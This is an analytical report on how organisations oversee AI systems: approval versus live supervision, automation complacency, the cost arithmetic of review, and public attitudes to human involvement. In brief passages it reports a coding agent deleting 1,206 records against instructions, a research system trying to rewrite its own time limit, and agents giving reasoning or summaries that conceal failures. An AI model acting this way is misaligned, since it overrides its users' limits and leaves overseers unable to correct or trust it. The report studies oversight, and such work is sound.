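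Passi and Singh call this advance work steering. Their other two practices are auditing afterwards and monitoring in real time. The three largely match Baum and Laux's supervision in advance, delayed supervision and live supervision. But Passi and Singh count compulsory approvals during a run as monitoring, while this report classes them as approval gates. Passi and Singh's cases explain well how supervisors can miss a fault when the result looks good. However, the cases come from one laboratory and don't measure how often supervisors miss such faults or whether meeting all four conditions helps them catch more.

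### Harm before anyone looks

Supervisors who check an agent's work after it acts can be too late to prevent harm. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case from *Fortune* in which an entrepreneur was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had written his key constraints in capital letters. The agent performed well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 executive records.

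His constraints were instructions, which a system can fail to follow, so taking away the agent's permission to delete records would have been safer. Even a limit written into software can fail if the system can edit it. Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, a research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

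Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible. But its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is how the consultancy delivers its memos. A monthly sample protects a firm less when all its outputs are hard to take back than when it can quietly replace them.

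### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Live supervision gives the partner a chance to act in time, but she may no longer be able to use it well. People who monitor an automated task instead of doing it themselves become worse at noticing trouble and at taking over when it comes. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and were discussing it in connection with automated flight in the 1980s.

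Part of the problem is that the partner loses situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is going on and understand it. When she wrote the memos herself, she knew that one client was about to sell a warehouse and that another was in a dispute with the tax office. After a year of watching the queue, she knows only what the memos contain. If an alert appears at ten to five, she has ten minutes to learn a case she would once have already known.

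She also loses practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so she is least prepared when she is most needed. They recommend that organisations adopt procedures to preserve people's skills. At the consultancy, the partner could write a few memos each week without the AI.

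A more reliable system can make it harder for a reviewer to stay vigilant. If one memo in twenty is faulty and the firm sends sixty a day, the partner has about three faults a day to find. If the rate falls to one in a thousand, she could read every memo for three weeks without seeing a fault. Fewer clients receive bad advice, but she has less reason to expect the next bad memo and less practice at recognising it.

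Most of this argument rests on decades of research into other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence for AI agents as still emerging.

### When the system reports on itself

Some alerts depend on the system's own account of its work. The consultancy might ask the AI to give each memo a confidence score and alert the partner to the low ones. If the AI has misread the client's question, it may still give the memo a high score, and the partner won't be alerted. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents can produce reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions, and summaries that conceal failures.

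Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and that even a coherent explanation may not help a reviewer understand what happened. The partner needs evidence that the AI didn't write. The mail server records which memos went out, and a tax office's rejection of a form alerts the partner whether or not the AI was confident.

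An agent's requests for help are still useful because they give a supervisor a reason to look at its work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A supervisor therefore can't treat the absence of questions as a sign that the work is sound.

### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

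Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI in their ordinary jobs, whereas most experiments on overseeing AI are short and take place in laboratories. The tutors worked on a university statistics course in which 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant, ALA. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how ALA should have behaved. This supervision was delayed, since the students had already received ALA's answers. With 2,493 interactions over the course, the tutors skipped most of them.

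One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. The researchers sorted the tutors' comments by five qualities of good work: stimulation, a sense of mastery, autonomy, connection with others, and tolerable demands.

The tutors described the reading as boring and tedious, and they couldn't see what their feedback achieved. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". Workload was less of a problem, as the tutors had enough freedom and found the demands manageable.

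The tutors' feedback changed ALA only once, in week 9, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. That week, the researchers condensed the feedback into new instructions to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. For the first two months, the tutors were hardly on the loop in the sense used here, because nothing they wrote changed ALA or reached a student.

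In the same week, the researchers added five features to the tutors' software. One was a filter that let tutors choose conversations by length and other criteria, and seven of the eight tutors valued it because they could concentrate on conversations that interested them. The filter made the work less dull, but the conversations tutors find interesting are a poor guide to how ALA behaves in general. A firm that offers such a filter should also assign a random sample of conversations.

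A page where tutors could share conversations with each other was also popular. They had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. Another feature let tutors message a student directly about a misunderstanding or a mistake by ALA, so they could correct a single result without waiting for the system to change. The students couldn't reply. The last two features let tutors save conversations for later and receive comments on their own feedback. One tutor wanted those comments more often and in real time.

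After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth tutor's rating stayed the same. Yet in the final workshop, the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't make up for a missing link between what supervisors do and what the system does next.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had judged the same kind of issue in opposite ways in two conversations. Software can reveal such disagreements, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave.

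The study had only eight tutors on one course, too few for statistical tests on the questionnaires, and they had the new features for only about three weeks. The features arrived together with the change to ALA, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to any single change. The study examined how the work felt to the tutors but didn't measure how many of ALA's mistakes they caught. Bored supervisors who see no effect from their work may well read less carefully, but the study didn't test that.

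### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 to early 2026, shows how users' choice of supervision changed with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, which put them in the loop. Users could instead let it approve everything automatically and interrupt it if they saw something wrong, which put them on the loop.

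People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less enthusiastic about the same study, and says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

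The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it looks. A user who approves each action can reject the ones she objects to, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way to object, so she will interrupt more even if she finds no more faults than before. Many interruptions also have little to do with faults. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone.

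The rise in automatic approval also has explanations other than growing skill. Anthropic acknowledges that some users were changing a default they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), contains signs of complacency. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and 62% of them had at some point bypassed the requests or turned them off for shell commands, which act directly on the computer. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

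The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing users' approvals with an automated check, which became the default on several of its plans in August 2026. Still, if approvers miss most dangerous commands, users who stop approving each action may lose less protection than it seems. But someone who approves a dangerous command when the software stops to show it to her is also unlikely to notice it scrolling past.

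Other figures suggest that users supervise with some skill. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to think harder about decisions that shape the rest of the work, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less evidently didn't ruin the results, but improvements in the software could explain both changes.

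The shift from approving to interrupting probably reflects both skill and complacency. Experienced users have learned where the agent tends to go wrong, and they have also grown tired of the requests. All these figures come from a developer that benefits when its agents run longer without a person, and in the autonomy study, Claude classified much of the data. Claude Code's users are also mostly writing software, where they can often find a mistake by running the code, while the consultancy has no such test for a memo.

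The autonomy study found that people were less involved in harder work, with some human involvement apparent in 87% of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's likely explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. Neither explanation shows whether those users would notice a serious mistake. Researchers could test this by planting harmless faults in sessions that run on automatic approval and comparing how often new and experienced users interrupt in time. Anthropic's test measured only how well people judge requests for approval, because it put its dangerous commands in those requests.

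## How organisations divide cases between approval and supervision

The consultancy's partner can't read every memo carefully, and a monthly sample comes too late for a client who has already missed a deadline. The firm can hold some memos for approval and release the rest under supervision, but it needs a way to choose which to hold.

Six features of a memo bear on the choice.

| Feature | Points towards approval | Points towards supervision |
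|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A mistake could cost the client $50,000 | A mistake could cost the client $100 |
| Reversibility | The client will sign a contract because of it | The firm can send a correction next week |
| Chance of error | The rule is disputed | The rule is published and clear |
| Novelty | The tax is new this year | The system has explained this form 500 times |
| Ease of checking | The answer is in one regulation | A check means redoing the research |
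| Volume | Ten such memos a week | A thousand such memos a week |

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a matrix that rates how much the AI's output influences a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. The consequences rating is based on the severity and probability of harm and whether anyone would detect the error in time. They rate bank loans high on both, so a loan officer makes the final decision. Predictions of which students will drop out have high influence and medium consequences, so counsellors check them before anyone acts. Appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequences, so it runs by itself under supervision.

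Kandikatla and Radeljić call the loan officer's role "human-in-command" and the counsellors' role "human-in-the-loop", but both are approval gates if nothing can happen without the person. The matrix is an untested proposal with some unresolved problems. Medium risk can fall under either approval or supervision, and the paper elsewhere classes credit approvals as "human-in-the-loop". It also calls for human confirmation or strict human authority for collision avoidance in self-driving cars, where a driver would rarely have time to approve an action.

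Detectability is a less clear guide to choosing between approval and supervision than the matrix suggests. If nobody would notice a mistake in a memo until the client received a penalty, the firm has a reason to check the memo before release. But if the partner wouldn't notice the mistake either, holding the memo for her approval only delays it. The firm would need to use a different reviewer or kind of check, or not use AI for that type of memo.

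*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for cases above a set value and cases involving vulnerable people, and monitoring for all other cases. The same mistake can harm vulnerable people more than others. For example, a $2,000 penalty that is a nuisance to a large company might close a small shop.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule brings most of these features together. Let *p* be the chance that a memo is faulty, *L* the loss if a faulty memo goes out, *c* the cost of reviewing it, and *s* the reviewer's detection rate, assuming that she properly repairs whatever she detects. (*p* and *s* correspond to *e* and *d* in the earlier calculation of whether a reviewer improves the result, except that *p* can now differ from memo to memo.)

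If the firm releases the memo unread, the expected loss is *pL*. If someone reviews it first, the firm pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *s*)*L* from the faults she misses. Review is cheaper when *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

If 5% of memos are faulty, the reviewer catches 70% of the faults, and a review costs $20, approval is worthwhile when a fault would cost more than about $571. In the rule, *L* reflects stakes and reversibility, *p* reflects the chance of error and novelty, and *s* and *c* both reflect ease of checking. The rule doesn't include volume, although volume affects how well and how quickly people review.

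Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Its threshold depends on the chance of error that remains after review, which here is *p*(1 − *s*). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version for a perfect reviewer, where *s* is 1 and review is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*. Under this version, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to review if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but should go out without review if it costs 40%.

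Factories faced the same choice with suppliers' parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, by which inspecting either every part or none gives the lowest total cost under certain conditions. One condition is that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a later test. Memos have no such test, and a client may never discover that one was wrong.

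The all-or-none result still holds if the memos all look equally risky. If the firm reviews a random share *x* of them, the expected cost per memo is *pL* + *x*(*c* − *psL*), which changes in a straight line as *x* grows. The firm should review every memo if the bracket is negative, because each extra review then saves money, and none if it is positive. A random 10% sample is never the cheapest way to prevent losses, so the firm needs another reason to take one.

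### A thousand memos a week

In this illustrative example, a consultancy produces 1,000 memos a week, of which 5% are faulty. A review takes 12 minutes and catches 70% of faults. An automatic flag marks 20% of the memos, and those contain 60% of the faults. All reviews happen before release.

| What the firm reviews | Hours | Faults caught | Faulty memos released | Faults caught per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
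| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | – |
| A random 10% | 20 | 3.5 | 46.5 | 1.75 |
| The flagged 20% | 40 | 21 | 29 | 5.25 |
| Everything | 200 | 35 | 15 | 1.75 |

The figures for the random sample are averages. If a client's memo is faulty, the sample has only a 7% chance of catching the fault, because the memo has a 10% chance of being selected and the reviewer has a 70% chance of seeing the fault. But the firm has about a 97% chance of catching at least one fault across the 100 memos, because the chance of catching none is 0.965^100, or about 3%.

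Sampling therefore measures a system better than it protects individual clients. The firm learns that the system makes mistakes and, over several weeks, roughly how many. A single week's count is unreliable, because the reviewer could easily find one fault in one week and six in the next even if the system hasn't changed.

The flag does better because about 15% of the flagged memos are faulty, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Under the rule, a $20 review is worthwhile for a flagged memo when a fault would cost more than about $190, and for an unflagged memo when it would cost more than about $1,143. For a type of memo where a fault costs about $500, the firm should hold the flagged memos for approval and release the others under supervision.

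The firm should still sample the unflagged memos. They contain 20 faults a week, and if nobody reads them, the firm can't tell when the flag has stopped working. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing the flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review of unflagged cases.

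### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never introduce a fault into a sound memo. If they do so in a share *f* of the sound memos they review, and each spoiled memo costs as much as a faulty one, the condition becomes (*ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*)*L* > *c*. With *f* at 2%, the loss that justifies reviewing a typical memo more than doubles, from $571 to $1,250. For the unflagged memos, the bracketed term is negative, so reviewing them would add more faults than it removed, and no loss would be large enough to justify it.

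In the theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone than a person assisted by it if people overlook how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. If they combined both sets of information correctly, the person would always add something. In this model, better training or a better display can therefore keep human review worthwhile at higher levels of AI ability.

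Delay is another omission. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the reviewers as a queue. The average wait before a review begins is

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*²)/2 × *m*,

where *ρ* is the share of time that the reviewers are busy, *m* is the average time each task takes them, and *v* is the standard deviation of that time divided by its average. Suppose the partner works alone and her reviews average 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. If she is busy 80% of the time, a memo waits 48 minutes on average. At 95%, it waits almost four hours.

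Faults that reviewers miss lengthen the queue if they come back as complaints and corrections. Most memos pass quickly but a few take days, which raises *v*. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can therefore shorten the average task and still lengthen the average wait. In their model, a reviewer with a long queue rationally checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each, because every minute of checking delays the rest.

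Overload can also hide its own effects. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that an institution observes only the errors it detects. Suppose the consultancy's output doubles to 2,000 memos a week and hurried reading cuts the detection rate from 70% to 35%. The reviewers still catch 35 faults a week, so their reports look the same, but the number of faults that reach clients rises from 15 to 65.

The rule also depends on whose loss the firm counts. A wrong memo might cost the client $50,000 and the firm a $1,000 refund. If the firm sets *L* at $1,000, it will release many memos that its clients would want someone to check. Some reasons for approval can't be included in *L*, such as a client's wish to have a named person answer for the advice, or a law that requires a human decision.

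### Choosing which cases to escalate

Organisations can escalate a memo under a fixed rule, such as "hold every memo about a disputed tax position", or in response to a signal about that particular memo. Fixed rules are easy to explain and audit, but they miss errors in routine memos. A signal can catch those errors if it correlates with them.

An AI's stated confidence can be a weak guide to whether it is right when a person disagrees with it, which is when a firm most needs a reliable one. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 expert humans and 16 AI agents compete in teams in a question-answering game. When the person and the AI disagreed, the model's reported confidence predicted which answers were right little better than chance. The teams still beat either people or AI alone. A quiz differs from tax advice, but a firm that escalates only the memos on which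 the AI reports low confidence should first test whether those scores separate its own good memos from its bad ones.

Checks against other information don't depend on the AI's confidence. Lonkar gives an invented example in which software reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in rather than going out. The digits are right, so the mistake would barely affect a measure of reading accuracy, but the statement's running balance no longer adds up. The system sends the case to a person and blocks the posting until they resolve it. The consultancy could likewise compare every deadline in a memo with an official calendar.

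Novelty is a useful signal, but it produces false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that monitoring needs a way to distinguish a bad action from an unusual one. A memo for the firm's first shipping client will look unusual even if it is correct, and a check for novelty will miss a familiar mistake.

The threshold should also depend on what the memo concludes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that one threshold for all predictions can't account for errors that are worse in one direction than the other. Suppose wrongly telling a client not to file a form leads to a $5,000 penalty, while wrongly telling a client to file wastes $300 of work. If a review costs $20 and catches 70% of errors, a memo that says "don't file" should require approval when its chance of error exceeds about 0.6%, and one that says "file" only when it exceeds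 about 9.5%.

If the firm has time for only a fixed number of reviews, it should start with the memos where review saves the most and work down the list, so that each review saves less than the one before. In the example of 1,000 memos, the first 40 hours catch 21 faults and the remaining 160 hours only 14. According to the paper, when the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, escalation raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. Her overall record can be misleading, because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for her too.

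### A generalist or a specialist

The same arithmetic can help the firm decide who should review. Suppose a generalist catches 70% of faults at $20 a review, and a tax specialist catches 90% at $80. The specialist catches an extra 20% of faults for an extra $60, so her review is worth the extra cost when *p* × 0.2 × *L* exceeds $60.

| Loss from a fault | No review | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
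| $1,000 | *p* below about 2.9% | *p* from 2.9% to 30% | *p* above 30% |
| $50,000 | *p* below about 0.06% | *p* from 0.06% to 0.6% | *p* above 0.6% |

At a 5% error rate, the generalist is the better choice for the $1,000 memos and the specialist for the $50,000 ones. A firm that sent every memo to its specialists would pay for skill that most memos don't need, and the specialists might be too busy for the memos that do need it.

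These detection rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the real gap between the specialist and the generalist. If the specialist caught only 75% of faults, she would justify her extra cost on a $50,000 memo only if the error rate were above 2.4%. If she also spoiled fewer sound memos than the generalist, she would be worth more than the table shows.

### Starting in the loop

Organisations seem to begin with approval and expect to loosen it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about generative AI in software engineering, held in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners from fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. Human review before action was the near-universal default. Many expected to move to supervision, but organisations that had done so were still rare.

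An engineering consultant who worked on underwater vehicles said people should always be in the loop at the start, and that organisations could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In one case he described, engineers moved too fast and extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle in a test environment and triggered its own emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests rather than the autonomy.

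Some organisations divide the work by task. One company that modernises old software lets AI agents analyse how existing programs function but leaves major architectural decisions to people. A bank in the study instead requires a human in the loop for every AI system. Its engineering lead acknowledged that this limits the benefits but described it as a deliberate trade-off for lower risk.

Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that problems arise when what an organisation lets AI do doesn't match the testing, data controls, technical limits and human oversight that support it. The mismatch creates risk when AI has too much authority and friction when there are too many safeguards. By the rule above, the bank's policy creates friction wherever *psL* is less than *c*. The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show how common each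 arrangement is. Software teams can also test their outputs in ways that a tax adviser can't.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Dividing cases by risk doesn't settle who is accountable for them. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used every day. They found that the authority to make a decision could be separated from accountability for it.

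| Role of the AI | Example | Who has the authority | What the worker answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags a possible bleed on a scan | The physician | Her own decision |
| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan | The system | Explaining the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Assigns shifts or recommends a candidate | The system's output, by default | Any departure from that output |

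The bankers were in the most awkward position. One said of refused loans, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Others described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters. The bankers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. A banker who can only deliver such a decision is neither in the loop nor on it, even if the customer deals with a person.

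A person whose approval is required can still be in the manager role. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A person must approve every hire, but needs a reason only when disagreeing with the AI.

Lee and colleagues recommend asking where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what those workers will need. At the consultancy, an associate who has to defend released memos to clients should be able to see the memos' sources and reopen a case. The study's main weakness is that each role came from a single field, with all the assistants in healthcare and all the arbiters in finance, so the interviews can't separate the effects of the role from those of the industry.

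### Evidence for moving to supervision

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that the approval step is no longer needed, because the partner may have approved the memos without reading them. The firm needs to know how often the system is wrong and how well the firm could find and fix mistakes after release.

Even an honest record with no errors proves less than it seems to. Lonkar shows that if *n* independent checks find no errors, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A firm would need about 2,995 checks without an error to show, at that confidence level, that the rate is below one in a thousand. Checks on similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks, because a hundred memos about the same form may all be right for the same reason and may be little guide to how other forms are handled.

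A firm can use the review rule to work out how much evidence it needs before moving a type of memo from approval to supervision. It can count the share of reviews that catch a fault, which is the product *ps*. Review stops paying for itself when that share falls below *c*/*L*, the cost of a review divided by the loss from a fault. If a review costs $20 and a fault loses $1,000, the limit is 2%, and 149 reviews in a row without a catch would be enough to support the move with 95% confidence. If a fault loses $50,000, the limit is 0.04% and the firm would need about 7,490 such reviews.

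Reviews may rarely catch a fault because the AI is good or because the reviewer is careless. In both cases, the review may not be worth paying for, but the memos are safe to release without it only if the AI is good. The firm can find out which explanation is right by planting known faults in the queue, or by having a second person independently review some of the same memos.

Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit for each critical type of error, so that good results on one can't offset bad results on another in an average. The consultancy might require evidence on wrong deadlines, wrong tax rates and invented regulations, and release only the types of memo that pass on all three. Lonkar's scale of deployment has a similar middle stage, in which specified low-risk categories go through automatically and people still handle the uncertain and critical cases. The framework comes without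 data, so nobody has yet shown that firms following it make fewer mistakes.

How soon mistakes come to light also matters. An aviation planner in Bosch and colleagues' study found AI most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where results appear within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning. If the tax office rejects a wrong form within days, the consultancy can supervise those memos and correct its mistakes quickly. A flaw in advice on company structure might surface only in an audit three years later, after hundreds of clients had followed the advice. Those memos need approval before release for longer, even if their measured error rate is the same.

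Organisations also need evidence that their supervision tools work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, audit and document AI in use. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic settings or over long periods. Before relying on an alert, the consultancy could run it for a month while the partner still approves every memo, then count the faults she caught that the alert missed.

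The firm should also decide in advance when to require approval again. Buyers of industrial parts inspect everything from a supplier they don't yet trust, inspect less as its record improves, and return to stricter inspection after bad deliveries. The consultancy could likewise restore approval for the affected memos after a new tax law, a new version of the AI or a rise in faults in the weekly sample.

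Sometimes an organisation moves from approval to supervision without anyone deciding to. The conceptual paper *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes how people can gradually stop challenging an AI system while titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the approval step broke down as volume grew. A firm can watch for both problems by tracking how often reviewers change an output and how many outputs go out unread.

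### One person in both roles

The partner at the consultancy approves the disputed memos and supervises the rest. Baum and Laux object that an approver has an interest in keeping the process moving, which is a good reason to separate the roles. Faas and colleagues add that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight, so the firm needs somebody to check whether the approval step works.

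The partner is badly placed to check her own approvals. If she misreads an exemption when she approves a memo, she will probably misread it again in the monthly sample. If a second person independently re-read all 1,000 memos in the example and also caught 70% of the faulty ones, the number of faulty memos would fall from 15 to 4.5. If the partner re-read them herself and made the same mistakes, it would stay at 15. The result with a real second reviewer would be somewhere in between, because colleagues with the same training miss some of the same errors.

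A telecoms architect in Bosch and colleagues' study applied the same principle to AI. He wanted one system to write code and another to produce the guardrails that check it, because a system that does both tests what it built rather than what it should have built.

Splitting the roles also has drawbacks. Someone who approves memos every day knows the clients and how the system tends to behave, and keeps up skills that a full-time supervisor loses. A small firm may have only one person who understands the subject. None of these studies compares giving one person both roles with splitting them between two people, so the case for separation rests on incentives and the chance of repeated mistakes.

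The partner can reasonably approve some memos and supervise others, but someone else should check a sample of the ones she approves. The firm should also set aside time for her supervision, because clients will call about a memo held up for approval but not about a released memo she never read.

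## Which arrangement stakeholders accept

Surveys and experiments show fairly clearly that most people want a human involved in decisions that matter to them. They provide much less evidence on whether people prefer a human who decides to one who supervises, because they rarely include supervision as a separate option. For example, two clients of the tax consultancy might both want a person involved in their advice, but one might insist that the partner approve each memo before it goes out, while the other might be equally happy for the partner to supervise the five o'clock queue.

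### Swiss adults before and after ChatGPT

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults twice, reaching 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents picked the way they thought best to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, pricing liability insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers across all seven.

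| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | No |
| AI, with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% | Yes |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% | No |
| Only a human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% | Yes |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% | No |

In 2023, about 92% of answers gave a human some role. About 66% left the decision itself to a human, with or without AI advice, up from about 60% in 2022. Support for human decisions with AI advice barely changed. The share of human-only answers rose, mostly as the share favoring AI decisions that a human checks fell.

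Baumann and colleagues treat an AI decision with human oversight as human-on-the-loop. But they told respondents that a human should "always check the decision" without specifying whether the decision waits for the check, so their wording could also describe an approval gate. The word "always" also rules out a supervisor who reads only a sample, as the consultancy's partner does each month. The survey therefore shows that more people want a human to decide than want a human to check an AI's decision, but not how many would accept a supervisor who leaves most decisions unread.

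People wanted the most human control over releasing prisoners, ending therapies, hiring and diagnosis. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted no AI involvement in such high-impact decisions, and only about 3% would let an AI end a therapy without human oversight. Respondents wanted less control over decisions about fake news and insurance, but demand for control rose there too. On a four-point scale, it rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Support for AI decisions with a human check grew only for hiring, from 17.7% to 20.1%.

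Views within a country also differ widely between groups. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Women's acceptance of AI diagnosis fell further than men's. People with only a general education became more critical of AI diagnosis, while those with university degrees hardly changed their view.

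Baumann and colleagues suspect that news stories about chatbot failures contributed to the shift, but two surveys of different people can't establish the cause. The second survey is also more than three years old, and respondents had in mind the AI systems of the time. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025 for *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found a similar pattern elsewhere. People tended to support AI more where it helps a human, as in medical diagnosis, and less where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties.

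The engineering practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed in 2026 expect to move in the opposite direction, from approval to supervision, as they gain confidence in their systems. They can see test results and track records that the public can't, so public confidence may not grow as fast.

### Job seekers and the choice between hiring systems

People can say they want human oversight without giving anything up for it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make trade-offs. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather have evaluate them. For example, one system might wrongly reject few qualified applicants but let the AI decide alone, while the other made more mistakes but had a human decide.

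In this method, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers set each system's six features at random. Systems with a human decision-maker were therefore as likely as the others to have a low error rate or a right of appeal. If people chose them more often, the human decision-maker was the reason. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that people chose a system, so 0.287 means 28.7 percentage points.

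| Feature | Compared with | Change in probability of choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | AI decides alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens applicants first, human decides | AI decides alone | +0.257 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 30% wrongly rejected | +0.285 |
| Appeal: a human re-reviews a rejection | No appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out: a human evaluates from the start on request | No opt-out | +0.129 |
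| Meaningful explanation | No explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | No audit | +0.068 |

People chose 32% of the systems in which the AI decided alone and 60% of those in which it made suggestions to a human. The average effect of the two human options was 0.272, about the same as the effect of preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified applicants. These are averages over many people and combinations of features, so they don't show that any particular applicant would accept that trade, and they could reflect the strong views of a minority.

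A human's involvement mattered about as much to the three-quarters of job seekers who said an AI system had evaluated them before (0.269) as to the rest (0.282). Wang and colleagues recruited the sample online, so it doesn't represent all US job seekers. They also presented every safeguard as free, although human review takes time and money in practice.

### The applicants no human sees

When the AI screens first, the human decides only among the applicants who pass, so anyone the AI rejects is in the same position as if the AI had decided alone. Yet job seekers valued this arrangement almost as highly as one in which the AI only makes suggestions, with a difference of 0.030. The difference didn't grow as the error rate rose, even though the human can't reverse the AI's wrongful rejections.

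Respondents may have expected to pass the screening, or they may have read "human decides" without thinking about which applications the human would see. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, people can accept a decision as properly made when it wasn't. An employer could gain most of the acceptance that comes with a human decision-maker while letting the AI reject most applicants without a human seeing their applications. The partner who signs sixty memos in ten minutes might reassure the consultancy's clients in the same way.

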